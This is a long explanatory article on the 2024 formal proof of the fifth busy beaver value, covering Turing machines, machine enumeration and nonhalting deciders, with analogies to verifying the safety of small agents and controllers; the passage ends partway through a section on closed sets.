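# What the proof of the fifth busy beaver value teaches about verifying small agents

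## Halting, busy beaver numbers and what counts as a small agent

The busy beaver problem asks how long a program of a given size can run if it starts with a blank memory and eventually stops. Tibor Radó, a mathematician at Ohio State University, posed it in 1962. For programs with five states and two symbols, the answer, written S(5), is 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge or bbchallenge, proved this in 2024. The complete proof, *Coq-BB5* (2024), came in May of that year from a contributor whom the others know only as mxdys. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) set out the argument for human readers in September 2025.

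The proof is named after Coq (now Rocq), a proof assistant. This software checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, once someone has written the proof in a formal language. Coq can also run programs inside a proof, which matters here because the argument covers 181,385,789 machines.

To establish the value, the collaboration had to find out what every program of this size does, including the programs that never stop. People who want guarantees about AI systems face a question of the same form, because they want to prove that a program controlling something will never do a particular harmful thing, however long it runs. Blanchard and colleagues do not make this comparison. Their paper mentions AI as a possible prover of such theorems, so any lesson for verifying agents needs a separate argument.

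### A Turing machine by hand

These programs are Turing machines, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape, which is a row of cells that is endless in both directions. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a head stands over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, here A to E, and this state is its only memory apart from the tape. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head select a rule, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With a suitable table, a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm that an ordinary computer can.

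Here is the table of the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. The entry 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B".

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | no rule | 0LA |

Busy beaver researchers write the same table on one line, as 1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA, with three dashes for the missing rule. The machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. The first seven steps follow, with the starting cell numbered 0 and the cells to its left given negative numbers.

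| After step | State | Head at cell | Cells −1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 0 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | D | 3 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | A | 2 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | C | 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | E | 0 | 0 1 0 1 1 |
| 7 | A | −1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |

Each row is a configuration, which consists of the machine's state, the position of its head and the content of its tape at one moment. The machine is deterministic and receives no input while it runs, so each configuration determines everything that happens afterwards.

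At step 6 the machine is in state E, which has no rule for reading a 0. The cell under the head holds a 1, so the run continues. Step 7 turns that 1 into a 0, and in steps 8 to 10 the machine writes 1s in cells −1, 0 and 1. It then moves left across the 1s in state D, and at step 15 it writes another 1 in cell −2 and moves to the blank cell beyond it in state A. The tape now holds six 1s in a row. It isn't obvious from the table that the run will ever end, but it does, the first time the machine reads a 0 in state E.

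### Halting and the two scores

A machine halts when it needs a rule that its table lacks. Blanchard and colleagues count the failed attempt as a step, so a machine with an empty table halts after one step.

S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol machine takes from a blank tape before halting. Finding it requires setting aside the machines that never halt and taking the longest run among the rest. We can show by hand that S(1) = 1. If the single state has no rule for reading 0, the machine halts at step 1. If it has one, the machine moves to another 0, stays in the same state and repeats the rule forever.

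Radó's game originally used a different score, Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that a halting n-state machine leaves on its tape (including a 1 that it may write as it stops). The machine that runs longest may not leave the most 1s. Brady reports in *The Busy Beaver Game and the Meaning of Life* that only one three-state machine runs for the maximum of 21 steps, and it leaves five 1s, while five other machines leave six. With five states, the machine above has the highest score on both measures and leaves 4,098 ones. The record table in bbchallenge's *BB(5)* lists a second machine that leaves just as many after about a quarter of the steps.

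S is the more useful of the two functions to know. In *Computer Studies of Turing Machine Problems*, Lin and Rado pointed out that if you know S(n), you can find Σ(n) by running every n-state machine for S(n) steps and counting the 1s on the tapes of those that stop. Finding S(n) from Σ(n) is less simple, because a count of 1s doesn't directly show that a machine still running will never stop.

### Why no program computes S for every n

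Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a program H existed, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if the program would halt, and halts if it would not. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The result also holds for machines that start on a blank tape, since extra states can write any input onto the tape before the main computation begins.

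A program that computed S would contradict this result. To decide whether a machine with n states halts, one could compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. By the definition of S, a machine that had not halted by then never would. Aaronson shows in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that even a computable upper bound on S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem.

This rules out a single program that returns S(n) for every n, but not a proof of S(5). There are finitely many five-state machines, and each either halts or does not, so a separate argument for each would settle the value even if no two arguments had anything in common. But the theorem leaves no assurance that a method that works for five states will work for six, or that anyone will find the arguments at all.

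Some of the arguments would have to be very hard. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that tests the even numbers in order and halts only if one of them fails, so a proof of the value of S(25) would have to deal with the conjecture. For larger machines, the value of S can be impossible to prove in a given theory, not just hard. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore cannot prove that the machine runs forever, or prove the value of S(748). Aaronson states the general result that any fixed sound theory whose axioms a program can list proves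 at most finitely many values of S.

### The five known values

| n | S(n) | Σ(n) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | early 1960s |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | early 1960s |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | 13 | 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 4,098 | 2024 |

Lin and Rado ran into "quite unexpected difficulties" with just three states. There are 16,777,216 three-state tables in their format, which they cut to 82,944 by symmetry and similar considerations. Their program ran each machine for 21 steps, then looked for repeating patterns in those still running. This left forty machines unresolved, which they examined by hand. They said luck had helped, since any of the forty might have had a record too bizarre for anyone to judge.

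Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady later solved it. His earlier programs had left 5,820 machines undecided. *The Determination of the Value of Rado's Noncomputable Function* (Brady, 1983) describes new programs that proved by induction that most of these machines repeat a growing pattern forever. Brady inspected the remaining 218 directly and found that none would halt. A reader of the paper has to trust that inspection, which was not formally checked for more than three decades. *Coq-BB5* has since confirmed that S(4) = 107.

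The five-state records rose quickly. Uwe Schult won a competition in Dortmund in 1983 with a machine that runs for 134,467 steps. By 1986 George Uhing, who built a hardware simulator from less than $100 worth of parts, had reached 2,358,064 steps. In September 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine whose table appears above. A single halting machine proves only a lower bound. Marxen and Buntrock (1990) noted in *Attacking the Busy Beaver 5* that the exact value requires a proof about every other machine. Their program left about 0.3 per cent of some 88 million machines undecided.

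Brady thought that nobody would ever close the gap, because the undecided five-state machines probably included one or more problems as elusive as Goldbach's conjecture. He first made the prediction about Uhing's records, allowing for later records to replace them. Blanchard and colleagues quote the 1990 version, which has Marxen and Buntrock's numbers. Brady's guess was sensible but wrong about five states, and Blanchard and colleagues call it surprising and lucky that no five-state machine poses such a problem. By 2020 no new champion had appeared for thirty years, and Aaronson conjectured that the 1989 machine was the winner. The collaboration that proved the conjecture formed two years later.

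### Small agents and safety properties

A small agent is a fixed program or network that has a short description and repeatedly turns observations and memory into actions. Examples include a thermostat, a lift controller, and a neural network with a few dozen units that steers a simulated car. "Small" refers only to the length of the description, so a small agent may still run for a long time or behave in complicated ways.

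A five-state Turing machine fits the definition if one treats the tape as its surroundings. The symbol under the head is the observation, the state is the memory, and writing and moving are the actions. Brady similarly described the universal Turing machine, which can imitate all others, as an active device of limited size that works on a passive medium of unlimited extent. Most agents have surroundings that are not passive. A tape changes only where the machine writes on it, whereas a lift's passengers can press buttons at any time.

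A safety property is a claim that a system never reaches a given kind of bad configuration. "The lift never moves with its doors open" is a safety property. "Every passenger eventually arrives" is not, because no single moment of a run could show it to be false. One bad moment refutes a safety property, but a run without one, however long, doesn't prove it, because a bad moment could still come later.

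Nonhalting has this form. Marxen and Buntrock describe a proof that a machine never halts as a prediction, exact enough to be certain, that the machine will never use an undefined rule. A safety claim can also be turned into a claim about halting. If the bad event is made the one situation for which the program has no rule, "never does the bad thing" becomes "never halts". In the table above, reading a 0 in state E could stand for the bad event. At step 6 the machine reaches state E but finds a 1 there. Much later it does read a 0 in state E, so the claim that it never does is false.

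The lift takes a little more work to translate. The program simulates the controller and the lift together, as a closed loop in which each acts on the other. After every simulated step, it checks whether the lift is moving with its doors open, and if so, it halts by entering a state without a rule. If the controller would stop for a harmless reason, the program idles forever instead, so it halts for no other reason. Passengers make many different runs possible, but if they have finitely many choices at each step, the program can try all sequences of one choice, then all sequences of two, and so on. It halts if and only if some sequence makes the lift move with its doors open. A proof that the program never halts therefore proves that the lift is safe, at least as far as the simulation matches the real lift.

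The simulating program is far larger than five states, so the theorem about S(5) does not certify any lift. The theorem also covers only one starting point, the blank tape. Brady called the move from blank tapes to arbitrary ones "a giant step", and Blanchard and colleagues still list it as an open question whether some five-state machine is universal when it starts on a suitable tape. If one is, then no program can decide, for every starting tape, whether that machine halts. Verifying an agent that has to be safe across many starting situations is therefore a harder problem than the one the collaboration solved. The method of proving that a program never reaches its missing rule could still carry over to agents.

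No such method can work for all programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what outputs a program gives for what inputs, then no program can decide correctly in every case which programs have it. Suppose a program that never answers lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any machine M, build a program that first runs M from a blank tape and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. (If a program that never answers has the property, the same argument applies to its opposite.) Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its number of states. It also does not rule out a proof about one particular program, a method that sometimes answers "unknown",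 or a complete method for programs whose memory has a fixed limit.

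## What running a small program does and does not show

The obvious way to find out whether a program stops is to run it and wait. This predicts the answer very well for five-state machines, and the proof of S(5) lets us measure how well because it establishes whether each machine on its list halts. Of the 181,385,789 machines, 48,379,894 halt. Blanchard and colleagues report how many halt within each step limit used in the proof. These counts can be used to calculate the odds that a machine still running at a given limit will eventually halt.

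| Steps run without halting | Machines still running | Machines that halt later | Share that halts later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 181,385,789 | 48,379,894 | about 1 in 4 |
| 130 | 133,018,354 | 12,459 | about 1 in 10,700 |
| 4,100 | 133,006,078 | 183 | about 1 in 727,000 |
| 47,176,870 | 133,005,895 | 0 | none |

Nearly all machines that halt do so early. If a machine picked at random from the list is still running at step 4,100, the chance that it will ever halt is about one in 727,000.

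General theorems support the same conclusion. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2005), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a single algorithm decides the halting problem for almost all Turing machines, although their proof depends on details of the machine model. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* assumes a probability distribution over running times and derives a cutoff from it. A program still running at the cutoff has only a small chance of ever stopping, and a later cutoff can make that chance arbitrarily small.

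These results describe populations, so the figure of one in 727,000 doesn't identify the 183 machines. It would also be different if the list counted machines another way. The figure was unavailable before 2024 because calculating it requires knowing how many of the machines still running at step 4,100 will halt later, which is what the observer wanted to find out by waiting.

### The champion's arithmetic

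The 1989 champion is one of the 183, and its long run follows a simple rule of arithmetic.

From time to time the machine is in state A on a blank cell, with an unbroken block of x 1s directly to its right and nothing else on the tape. It starts in this form with x = 0 and returns to it at step 15 with x = 6. From there it runs to the right end of the block, writes a few more 1s and turns back. On the way left it cycles through states A, C and E and erases two of every three 1s.

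The machine's state when it reaches the blank cell at the left end depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, it arrives in state A, and if the remainder is 1, it arrives in state C, both of which have a rule for reading a 0. If the remainder is 2, it arrives in state E, which has no such rule, so it halts.

If it doesn't halt, the machine sweeps back and forth to repair the block. Each sweep fills one gap of two cells and adds two 1s at the left end, so every three 1s become five. The next value of x is therefore:

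- (5x + 18)/3 if x leaves remainder 0;
- (5x + 22)/3 if x leaves remainder 1;
- none if x leaves remainder 2, because the machine halts.

According to *5-state busy beaver winner*, a page on the collaboration's BusyBeaverWiki, Michael Buro first demonstrated the rules behind the run in November 1990. Aaronson gives the rule in this form and compares it with the notoriously hard-to-analyse Collatz map, which halves even numbers and sends each odd x to 3x + 1.

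A round takes roughly 5x²/9 steps. There are about x/3 gaps to fill, and each needs a trip across the block and back. The block grows to about 5x/3 cells during the round, so an average round trip is also about 5x/3 steps long. If one counts the steps of each round exactly, the whole run looks like this:

| x | Remainder | Step at which the machine reaches x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 |
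| 16 | 1 | 88 |
| 34 | 1 | 365 |
| 64 | 1 | 1,272 |
| 114 | 0 | 4,029 |
| 196 | 1 | 11,986 |
| 334 | 1 | 34,763 |
| 564 | 0 | 99,170 |
| 946 | 1 | 279,477 |
| 1,584 | 0 | 783,504 |
| 2,646 | 0 | 2,187,471 |
| 4,416 | 0 | 6,093,864 |
| 7,366 | 1 | 16,955,767 |
| 12,284 | 2 | 47,152,294 |

The machine crosses the block once more from 12,284 and halts at step 47,176,870. An observer who stopped watching at step 4,100 would have seen it start from 114, with nine more rounds to come. The round that starts from 7,366 takes about 30 million steps, nearly two thirds of the run.

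### How lucky was the champion?

Suppose each remainder were a fair draw from 0, 1 and 2. Each value of x would then have a one in three chance of halting the machine, and a typical run would end after about three values. The champion passes 14 values before it meets one with remainder 2. The chance of that is (2/3)¹⁴, which is about 0.34 per cent, or one in 292. (The starting value of 0 is fixed and cannot halt the machine, so one might prefer to count 13 draws, which gives one in 195.)

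If the starting number is picked at random, the remainders really are fair draws. If x = 3k, the next value is 5k + 6, and if x = 3k + 1, it is 5k + 9. In both cases the next remainder depends on the remainder of k, about which the remainder of x gives no information. Each later round works the same way and depends on one more base-3 digit of the starting number. Among any 4,782,969 (3¹⁴) consecutive starting numbers, exactly 16,384 (2¹⁴) get through 14 values. But the champion always starts from 0, so its whole sequence of values is fixed.

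There is also a selection effect. *Collatz-like behavior of Busy Beavers* (2021) makes the same calculation for a four-state machine with a similar rule. That machine held a different record, for the longest time taken to enter a state that the machine never leaves. It also lasts 14 rounds, and the post puts the chance of this at 0.3 per cent. The post adds that people who search for long-running machines will find the lucky ones among many unlucky ones. A one in 292 run is no surprise if a few hundred machines follow such rules and the searchers keep the one that runs longest.

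The fair-draw model is useful for deciding which machines to simulate for longer, or which way to try to prove a result, but it can't establish what a particular machine does. Under the model, the champion's rule should eventually halt from every starting number, because the chance of continuing for m rounds, (2/3)ᵐ, shrinks towards zero as m grows. Yet −9 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, and (5 × (−9) + 18)/3 is −9 again, so a run from −9 never ends. The champion never meets this case because a tape cannot hold −9 ones, but the probabilities alone don't reveal the exception.

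Mathematicians call a conclusion "probvious" when a probabilistic model makes it look obvious. BusyBeaverWiki applies the word to a machine nicknamed Lucy's Moonlight, which behaves like a series of independent trials with the same chance of halting each time. Others have used such models to argue that the six-state machine Antihydra never halts. Blanchard and colleagues caution that all such arguments can be disputed. Bad models have given a 100 per cent chance of halting to machines that researchers later proved would run forever.

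### Fifty-one orders of magnitude of disorder

An observer might mistake the champion's very long run for an endless one. They might make the opposite mistake with Skelet #1, a five-state machine that runs forever but behaves so irregularly that it seems bound to reach its missing rule. As with the champion, only reading a 0 in state E would make it halt. The machine is named after Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, whose 2003 program failed to settle whether it halts.

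BusyBeaverWiki's *Skelet 1* describes the machine's tape as blocks of base-4 digits and filler. Now and then digits collide and leave debris, which the machine later clears away. The head stays near the right end of the tape, and the patterns it leaves behind on the left play no further part. After about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, the machine begins to repeat itself every 8,468,569,863 steps, each time further along the tape, so it never halts. The exact step at which the repetition begins is unknown, but the best calculation gives a 52-digit upper bound that is probably right to within about one repetition.

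At a billion steps a second, an ordinary simulation would need about 1.7 × 10³⁵ years to reach the cycle. *Skelet #1 is a translated cycler* reports that a simulator reached it in about 96 seconds by skipping many steps at a time, with the skips justified by a Coq proof. A run of 47,176,870 steps, long enough to see the champion halt, would cover less than one part in 10⁴⁴ of the steps needed to reach the cycle. Even if the run began inside the cycle, it would cover only about half a per cent of one period, so an observer would see no repetition.

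### When a step limit becomes a proof

Running each of the 133,005,895 nonhalting machines for 47,176,870 steps would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ steps in total, or about ten weeks on a processor that runs a billion steps a second. The collaboration did something close to this in 2022, with a list that left out machines whose first move is to write a 0. At the end, 88,664,064 machines were still running.

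Simulating the machines for 47,176,870 steps doesn't prove that any of those still running will run forever. As far as the simulation shows, any of them might halt at the next step, or after another 10⁵¹. Concluding that they never halt requires already knowing that S(5) is 47,176,870. That is circular, because proving that value requires proving that every machine still running at that point never halts.

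An independent upper bound on S(5), even a loose one, would have removed the circularity. If someone had proved that S(5) was below a trillion, the collaboration could in principle have finished by running each remaining machine for a trillion steps, or about 10²⁰ steps in total. Nobody had such a bound, and the collaboration obtained one only by proving, by means other than running them, that the remaining machines would never halt.

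Now that the bound is known, simulation alone can determine whether any five-state machine halts when started on a blank tape. A machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt. The observer can sometimes stop sooner, because Blanchard and colleagues also calculated that no halting five-state machine visits more than 12,289 cells, a record held by the same machine that runs for the most steps. If a machine reaches its 12,290th cell, it will never halt.

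### Test runs of an agent

An agent that has worked for a week without failing is much like a five-state Turing machine still running at step 4,100. The test has ruled out failures that would have come early in that run, which may be most of them, but the agent could still fail later. For five-state machines, the chance of late halting is known because someone has determined whether each one halts. No one has done the equivalent for agents, and nothing suggests that their failures are spread over time the way halting is in small Turing machines.

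Developers also choose agents because they do well in tests. Suppose halting is the fault, and a developer discards every five-state machine that halts within 4,100 steps. This removes 48,379,711 of the 48,379,894 faulty machines, which is a very good result for such a short test. The other 183 pass, and because they are deterministic, they will pass again however often the developer repeats the test.

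Testing is still enough to show that an agent is unsafe. Tests can also support a claim about how often an agent fails, if the test runs are independent samples of the conditions in which it will work. If 3,000 such runs produce no failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. The claim covers only runs of the length tested, and it no longer holds if the conditions change.

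Testing can prove that an agent never fails only if there is a known limit on how late the first failure can come. Some tasks have such a limit. For example, a controller that switches off after 1,000 steps cannot fail later, so it is enough to test every starting situation and every sequence of inputs for those 1,000 steps. For five-state machines started on a blank tape, the limit is S(5).

A repeated configuration also settles the matter when the agent and its surroundings are deterministic and receive nothing from outside. If every detail of both matches an earlier moment, the run must repeat the same loop forever, and the observer has already seen all of it. If b bits completely describe the agent and its surroundings, there are at most 2ᵇ configurations, so one must recur within 2ᵇ steps. For 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 steps, which a computer can run in an instant, but for 100 bits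 it is about 10³⁰. A Turing machine's tape is unlimited, so a five-state machine can run forever without repeating a configuration.

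## Listing every program that has to be checked

A proof about every five-state machine needs a complete list of them, and the obvious list is very long. The table of an n-state machine has 2n entries, one for each pair of state and symbol. Each entry is either missing or holds one of 4n rules, since there are two symbols to write, two directions to move and n next states. There are therefore (4n+1)²ⁿ tables, which for five states is 21¹⁰, or 16,679,880,978,201. At a million tables a second, reading them all would take more than six months.

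Most of these tables are redundant because a machine that starts on a blank tape may never use some of its rules, and many machines are copies of one another with the states or symbols renamed (Drozd, 2025, *performance hacks for bradys algorithm*).

Unused rules are the largest source of duplicates in the list. If the rule for reading a 0 in state A is 0RA, the machine moves right across the blank tape forever and never uses the other nine rules. There are 21⁹ ways to fill in those nine, so 794,280,046,581 tables produce the same behaviour.

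Renaming states accounts for less of the reduction. Every run starts in state A, but the other four states can be renamed in 24 ways without changing what the machine does. Swapping left and right throughout the table mirrors the run, which doubles the number of copies to 48. Removing only these copies would leave about 347 billion tables.

### Filling in rules only when a run needs them

Brady's doctoral thesis, from the early 1960s, introduced a way to avoid both kinds of waste, now called Tree Normal Form. It builds the machines while running them. The procedure, which bbchallenge's *Tree Normal Form* describes in detail, goes like this:

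1. Start with a machine that has no rules.
2. Run it on a blank tape until it needs a missing rule.
3. Make one new machine for each way of filling in that rule, and run each of these in turn.
4. If a proof shows that a machine never halts, go no further with it. It will never need its remaining missing rules, so filling them in would change nothing.
5. If nobody can yet tell whether a machine halts, set it aside as a holdout.

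Programs called deciders try to determine whether each machine halts as the procedure reaches it. A new rule may lead only to a state already in use or to the next unused state in alphabetical order, so the procedure doesn't list copies of a machine that differ only in their state names. The first move must be to the right, to avoid mirror images.

The machine with no rules is the root of a tree. Its first step requires a rule for reading a 0 in state A, and the restrictions leave four choices for that rule.

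| Rule for A reading 0 | What the machine does | Ways to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0RA | moves right forever, writing 0s | none |
| 1RA | moves right forever, writing 1s | none |
| 0RB | halts at step 2, with no rule for B reading 0 | 12 |
| 1RB | halts at step 2, with no rule for B reading 0 | 12 |

The 12 continuations come from two symbols, two directions and three possible next states, A, B or C.

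For two-state machines, we can count the whole tree by hand. There is no state C, so the two machines that halt at the first level have eight children each, or 16 in total. Only five of these 16 halt (four start with 1RB and one with 0RB), and they have 40 children between them. Each of the 40 has three rules and one missing entry. Filling that entry would leave the machine with no way to halt, so the tree stops there. The total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 40 = 61.

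The five-state tree leaves out complete tables for the same reason. The 1989 champion lies nine levels below the root. Its ancestors halt at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11 and 17, each because it lacks the next rule it needs. With the ninth rule added, the run continues to step 47,176,870.

Blanchard and colleagues give these totals:

| States | Possible tables | Nonhalting machines in the tree | Halting machines in the tree | All machines in the tree | Reduction factor |
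|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 42 | 19 | 61 | 107 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 3,645 | 1,772 | 5,417 | 891 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 609,216 | 249,693 | 858,909 | 8,121 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 | 181,385,789 | 91,958 |

At five states, renaming and mirror images account for a factor of at most 48 in the 91,958-fold reduction. The remaining factor of about 1,900 comes from leaving out unused rules and complete tables. The reduction improves with each added state, but the list still grows quickly. It is 211 times longer for five states than for four, and at six states it contains roughly 33 billion machines.

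### Why nobody knew the length of the list in advance

A machine in the tree has children only if it halts, so the shape of the tree depends on which machines halt, which the proof has to determine. If a holdout with two or more missing rules turns out to halt, its children join the list. BusyBeaverWiki warns that settling a holdout can therefore increase the number of holdouts.

Blanchard and colleagues say that finding the exact length of the list is as hard as computing S(5). Suppose the collaboration had known at the start that exactly 48,379,894 machines in the tree halt. It could have run all the machines side by side, adding children whenever one halted, until that many had halted. No other machine would ever halt, so the longest run so far would be S(5).

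Omitting a branch would have invalidated the proof, because S(5) is a maximum over all machines and the missing branch might contain the longest run. For example, the champion's ancestor that halts at step 17 has 20 children, including the champion. If a faulty decider had declared that this ancestor runs forever, none of the 20 would have appeared on the list. Even with a correct proof for every remaining machine, the collaboration would then have arrived at a value of S(5) that was too small.

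Duplicates only make the checking take longer. The proof for machines with two states and four symbols, which accompanies the S(5) proof, keeps copies that differ only in the names of their symbols, because the simpler procedure still produces a manageable list of 2,154,217 machines.

### From a trusted database to a checked list

The collaboration's early simulation left 88,664,064 machines undecided. These formed its "seed database", a list that its members had to trust. *bbchallenge seed db* (Stérin, 2021) describes the program that produced it, which largely followed Marxen and Buntrock's method but also stopped simulating any machine that visited more than 12,289 cells. According to *Re-constructing the seed database*, a 2022 forum thread, 14,322,029 of the machines had exceeded the step limit and 74,342,035 the space limit.

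Nobody had yet proved that these limits were high enough, but a limit that was too low could not have caused a machine to be missed, because any machine that exceeded it went into the database for further study.

The program's shortcuts were riskier because they discarded machines altogether. One of them dropped any machine that was still using only four states after 107 steps, the value of S(4). In the forum thread *Can we really discard machines after 107 steps*, a contributor asked whether such a machine might enter its fifth state later and then halt. Another contributor proved that it can't. If the machine is changed to halt whenever it would enter the fifth state, it becomes a four-state machine that has run for 107 steps without halting. It will therefore never halt, so the original machine never enters its fifth state.

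Other shortcuts pruned 944,579 machines, and all their descendants, as equivalent to machines elsewhere in the tree. For example, if a machine always steps to a neighbouring cell and straight back without changing anything, a machine that skips the detour eventually behaves the same way. In 2022 Shawn Ligocki, who had listed the five-state machines independently, noticed a mismatch in the totals, with 126,891,605 machines on Ligocki's list and 125,479,989 from the seed program, according to the thread *Number of 5-state machines*. Ligocki's list included every machine in the database, and most of the extra ones seemed to be machines that the shortcuts had removed. The seed program's developer conceded that the pruning had been "maybe a bit dangerous", since a bug in those rules would have compromised the database.

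The seed program also had two counting bugs. It left the pruned machines out of its total and counted some machines near the root several times, according to *Reproduction of the seed database*, by a contributor who rebuilt the database in 2023. The corrected total is 126,424,532. The remaining difference of 467,073 is probably due to descendants of pruned machines, which the seed program never generated.

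The rebuilt program found the same 88,664,064 undecided machines, which is good evidence that the original program did what its developer intended. It is weaker evidence that the list was complete, because the rebuilt program used the same pruning rules and would have repeated any mistake in them.

*Coq-BB5* made the database obsolete by generating the list inside the proof. It keeps a queue that starts with only the machine that has no rules. It removes a machine from the queue once a decider or an individual proof settles whether that machine halts, and adds the machine's children if it does. The search is complete when the queue is empty. The proof also includes a lemma that S can be found by considering only the machines this procedure lists, so Coq would not accept the proof if the program skipped a branch that mattered.

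This surprised most of the collaboration, who had expected the enumeration to be too hard to verify and too slow to run in a proof assistant. *Coq-BB5* also takes fewer shortcuts than the seed program. Marxen and Buntrock had considered only machines that begin by writing a 1, because a machine that begins with 0RB just wastes a step before continuing from state B on a blank tape. *Coq-BB5* includes both kinds, which adds about 54 million machines but makes the argument simpler. Vigouroux (2024), in *Formal verification of TNF enumeration*, separately worked on verifying the procedure in Lean, another proof assistant.

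### How large a network has as many versions?

The number of five-state tables, 21¹⁰, is just under 2⁴⁴, so it takes about 44 bits to specify one. A very small neural network, with 44 one-bit weights, has about as many possible settings. If each weight takes 32 bits, as is common, a network with only two weights has more possible settings than there are tables.

Some of the reductions also work for networks. A network with four inputs, eight hidden units, two outputs and a one-bit weight on every connection has 48 weights and about 281 trillion settings. Swapping hidden units doesn't change the output, much as renaming states B to E doesn't change what a Turing machine does. Each hidden unit has six weights, so there are 64 kinds of unit and 10,639,125,640 ways to choose eight units if their order doesn't matter. That is still 59 times the number of machines in the five-state tree. With eight-bit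 weights, there would be about 10¹¹⁵ settings, and ignoring the order of the hidden units would reduce this by a factor of at most 40,320.

Checking one program can also cover its mirror image, but only if the agent's surroundings are symmetrical too, as a blank tape is and a lift shaft isn't.

Leaving rules blank until they are used reduces the number of Turing machines to check more than any other method, but it has no direct counterpart for an ordinary network. Each rule in a Turing machine's table applies to only one situation, while each weight in a network can affect the output in many. A network usually needs nearly all its weights to choose its first action, so they can't be left blank until a later step.

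The saving also applies to agents that follow a table. A finite-state controller is a table that gives an action and a next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation. *A Generic Technique for Synthesizing Bounded Finite-State Controllers* (Hu and De Giacomo, 2013) describes a search for such controllers that works almost the same way as Tree Normal Form. The algorithm starts with an empty table, simulates the controller in its environment, and tries every possible rule when it needs one that is missing. It never generates renamed copies or controllers with unreachable memory states. Unlike a tape, though, the environment may respond to an action in several ways, and the algorithm has to follow all of them. It adds rules only for situations that can arise in its model of the environment, so if the model omits something that can really happen, the finished controller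 may have no rule for it.

*Constraint-Based Controller Synthesis in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observable Domains* (Pralet, Verfaillie and colleagues, 2010) applies a similar search to safety properties. In its example, a robot starts in one of the two middle cells of a grid with three columns and two rows. It can see only the walls around it, and the two starting cells look the same. If it moves east from the lower one, it enters a forbidden cell. The search can therefore reject every policy that moves east on seeing those walls, because no other rule can undo the violation.

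Removing equivalent controllers can also save a lot of work. *Isomorph-free Branch and Bound Search for Finite State Controllers* (Grześ, Poupart and Hoey, 2013) numbers memory states in the order in which the table first refers to them, and rejects tables in which two memory states do the same job. In a test on a phone application that assists people with dementia who wander, this pruning cut the search for controllers with six memory states from 4,156,430 evaluations to 143,943, and the search still found an equally good controller.

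### One policy or all of them

These counts matter for a claim about every policy of a given size. Checking whether one particular controller is safe doesn't require listing the others, just as deciding whether Skelet #1 halts doesn't require examining the other 181,385,788 machines. The difficulty then depends on how that controller behaves in its environment rather than on the size of its class.

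A claim about all policies is useful when the final policy is not yet known, for instance because a developer still has to choose or train it. Showing that no controller of a given size can do a task also requires such a claim. A single argument can sometimes cover a very large class without listing its members. For example, the proof that a machine with the rule 0RA never halts covers 21⁹ tables.

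*Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) does something similar for agents that see only part of their situation. One example is a slippery maze with six possible observations and four moves. A controller with two memory states needs 12 rules, each with eight options, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, such controllers. Suppose a controller must reach the exit with at least a certain probability. The method considers a larger class of policies, which can also use the agent's true location, something the real controllers can't see. If the best policy in this larger class fails the requirement, so do all the real controllers, and if the worst one meets it, they all do. Otherwise, the method divides the controllers into smaller groups and tries again on each.

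## Automatic methods that prove a program never stops

Of the machines on the checked list, 133,005,895 run forever, and each needs a proof. The collaboration generated nearly all these proofs with deciders, which return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Three deciders, called Loops, n-gram Closed Position Set and Repeated Word List, settled all but 77 of the nonhalting machines.

### Closed sets

A three-state machine, 1RB1LC_1LC1RB_---1LA, shows what such a proof needs.

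| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1LC | 1RB |
| C | no rule | 1LA |

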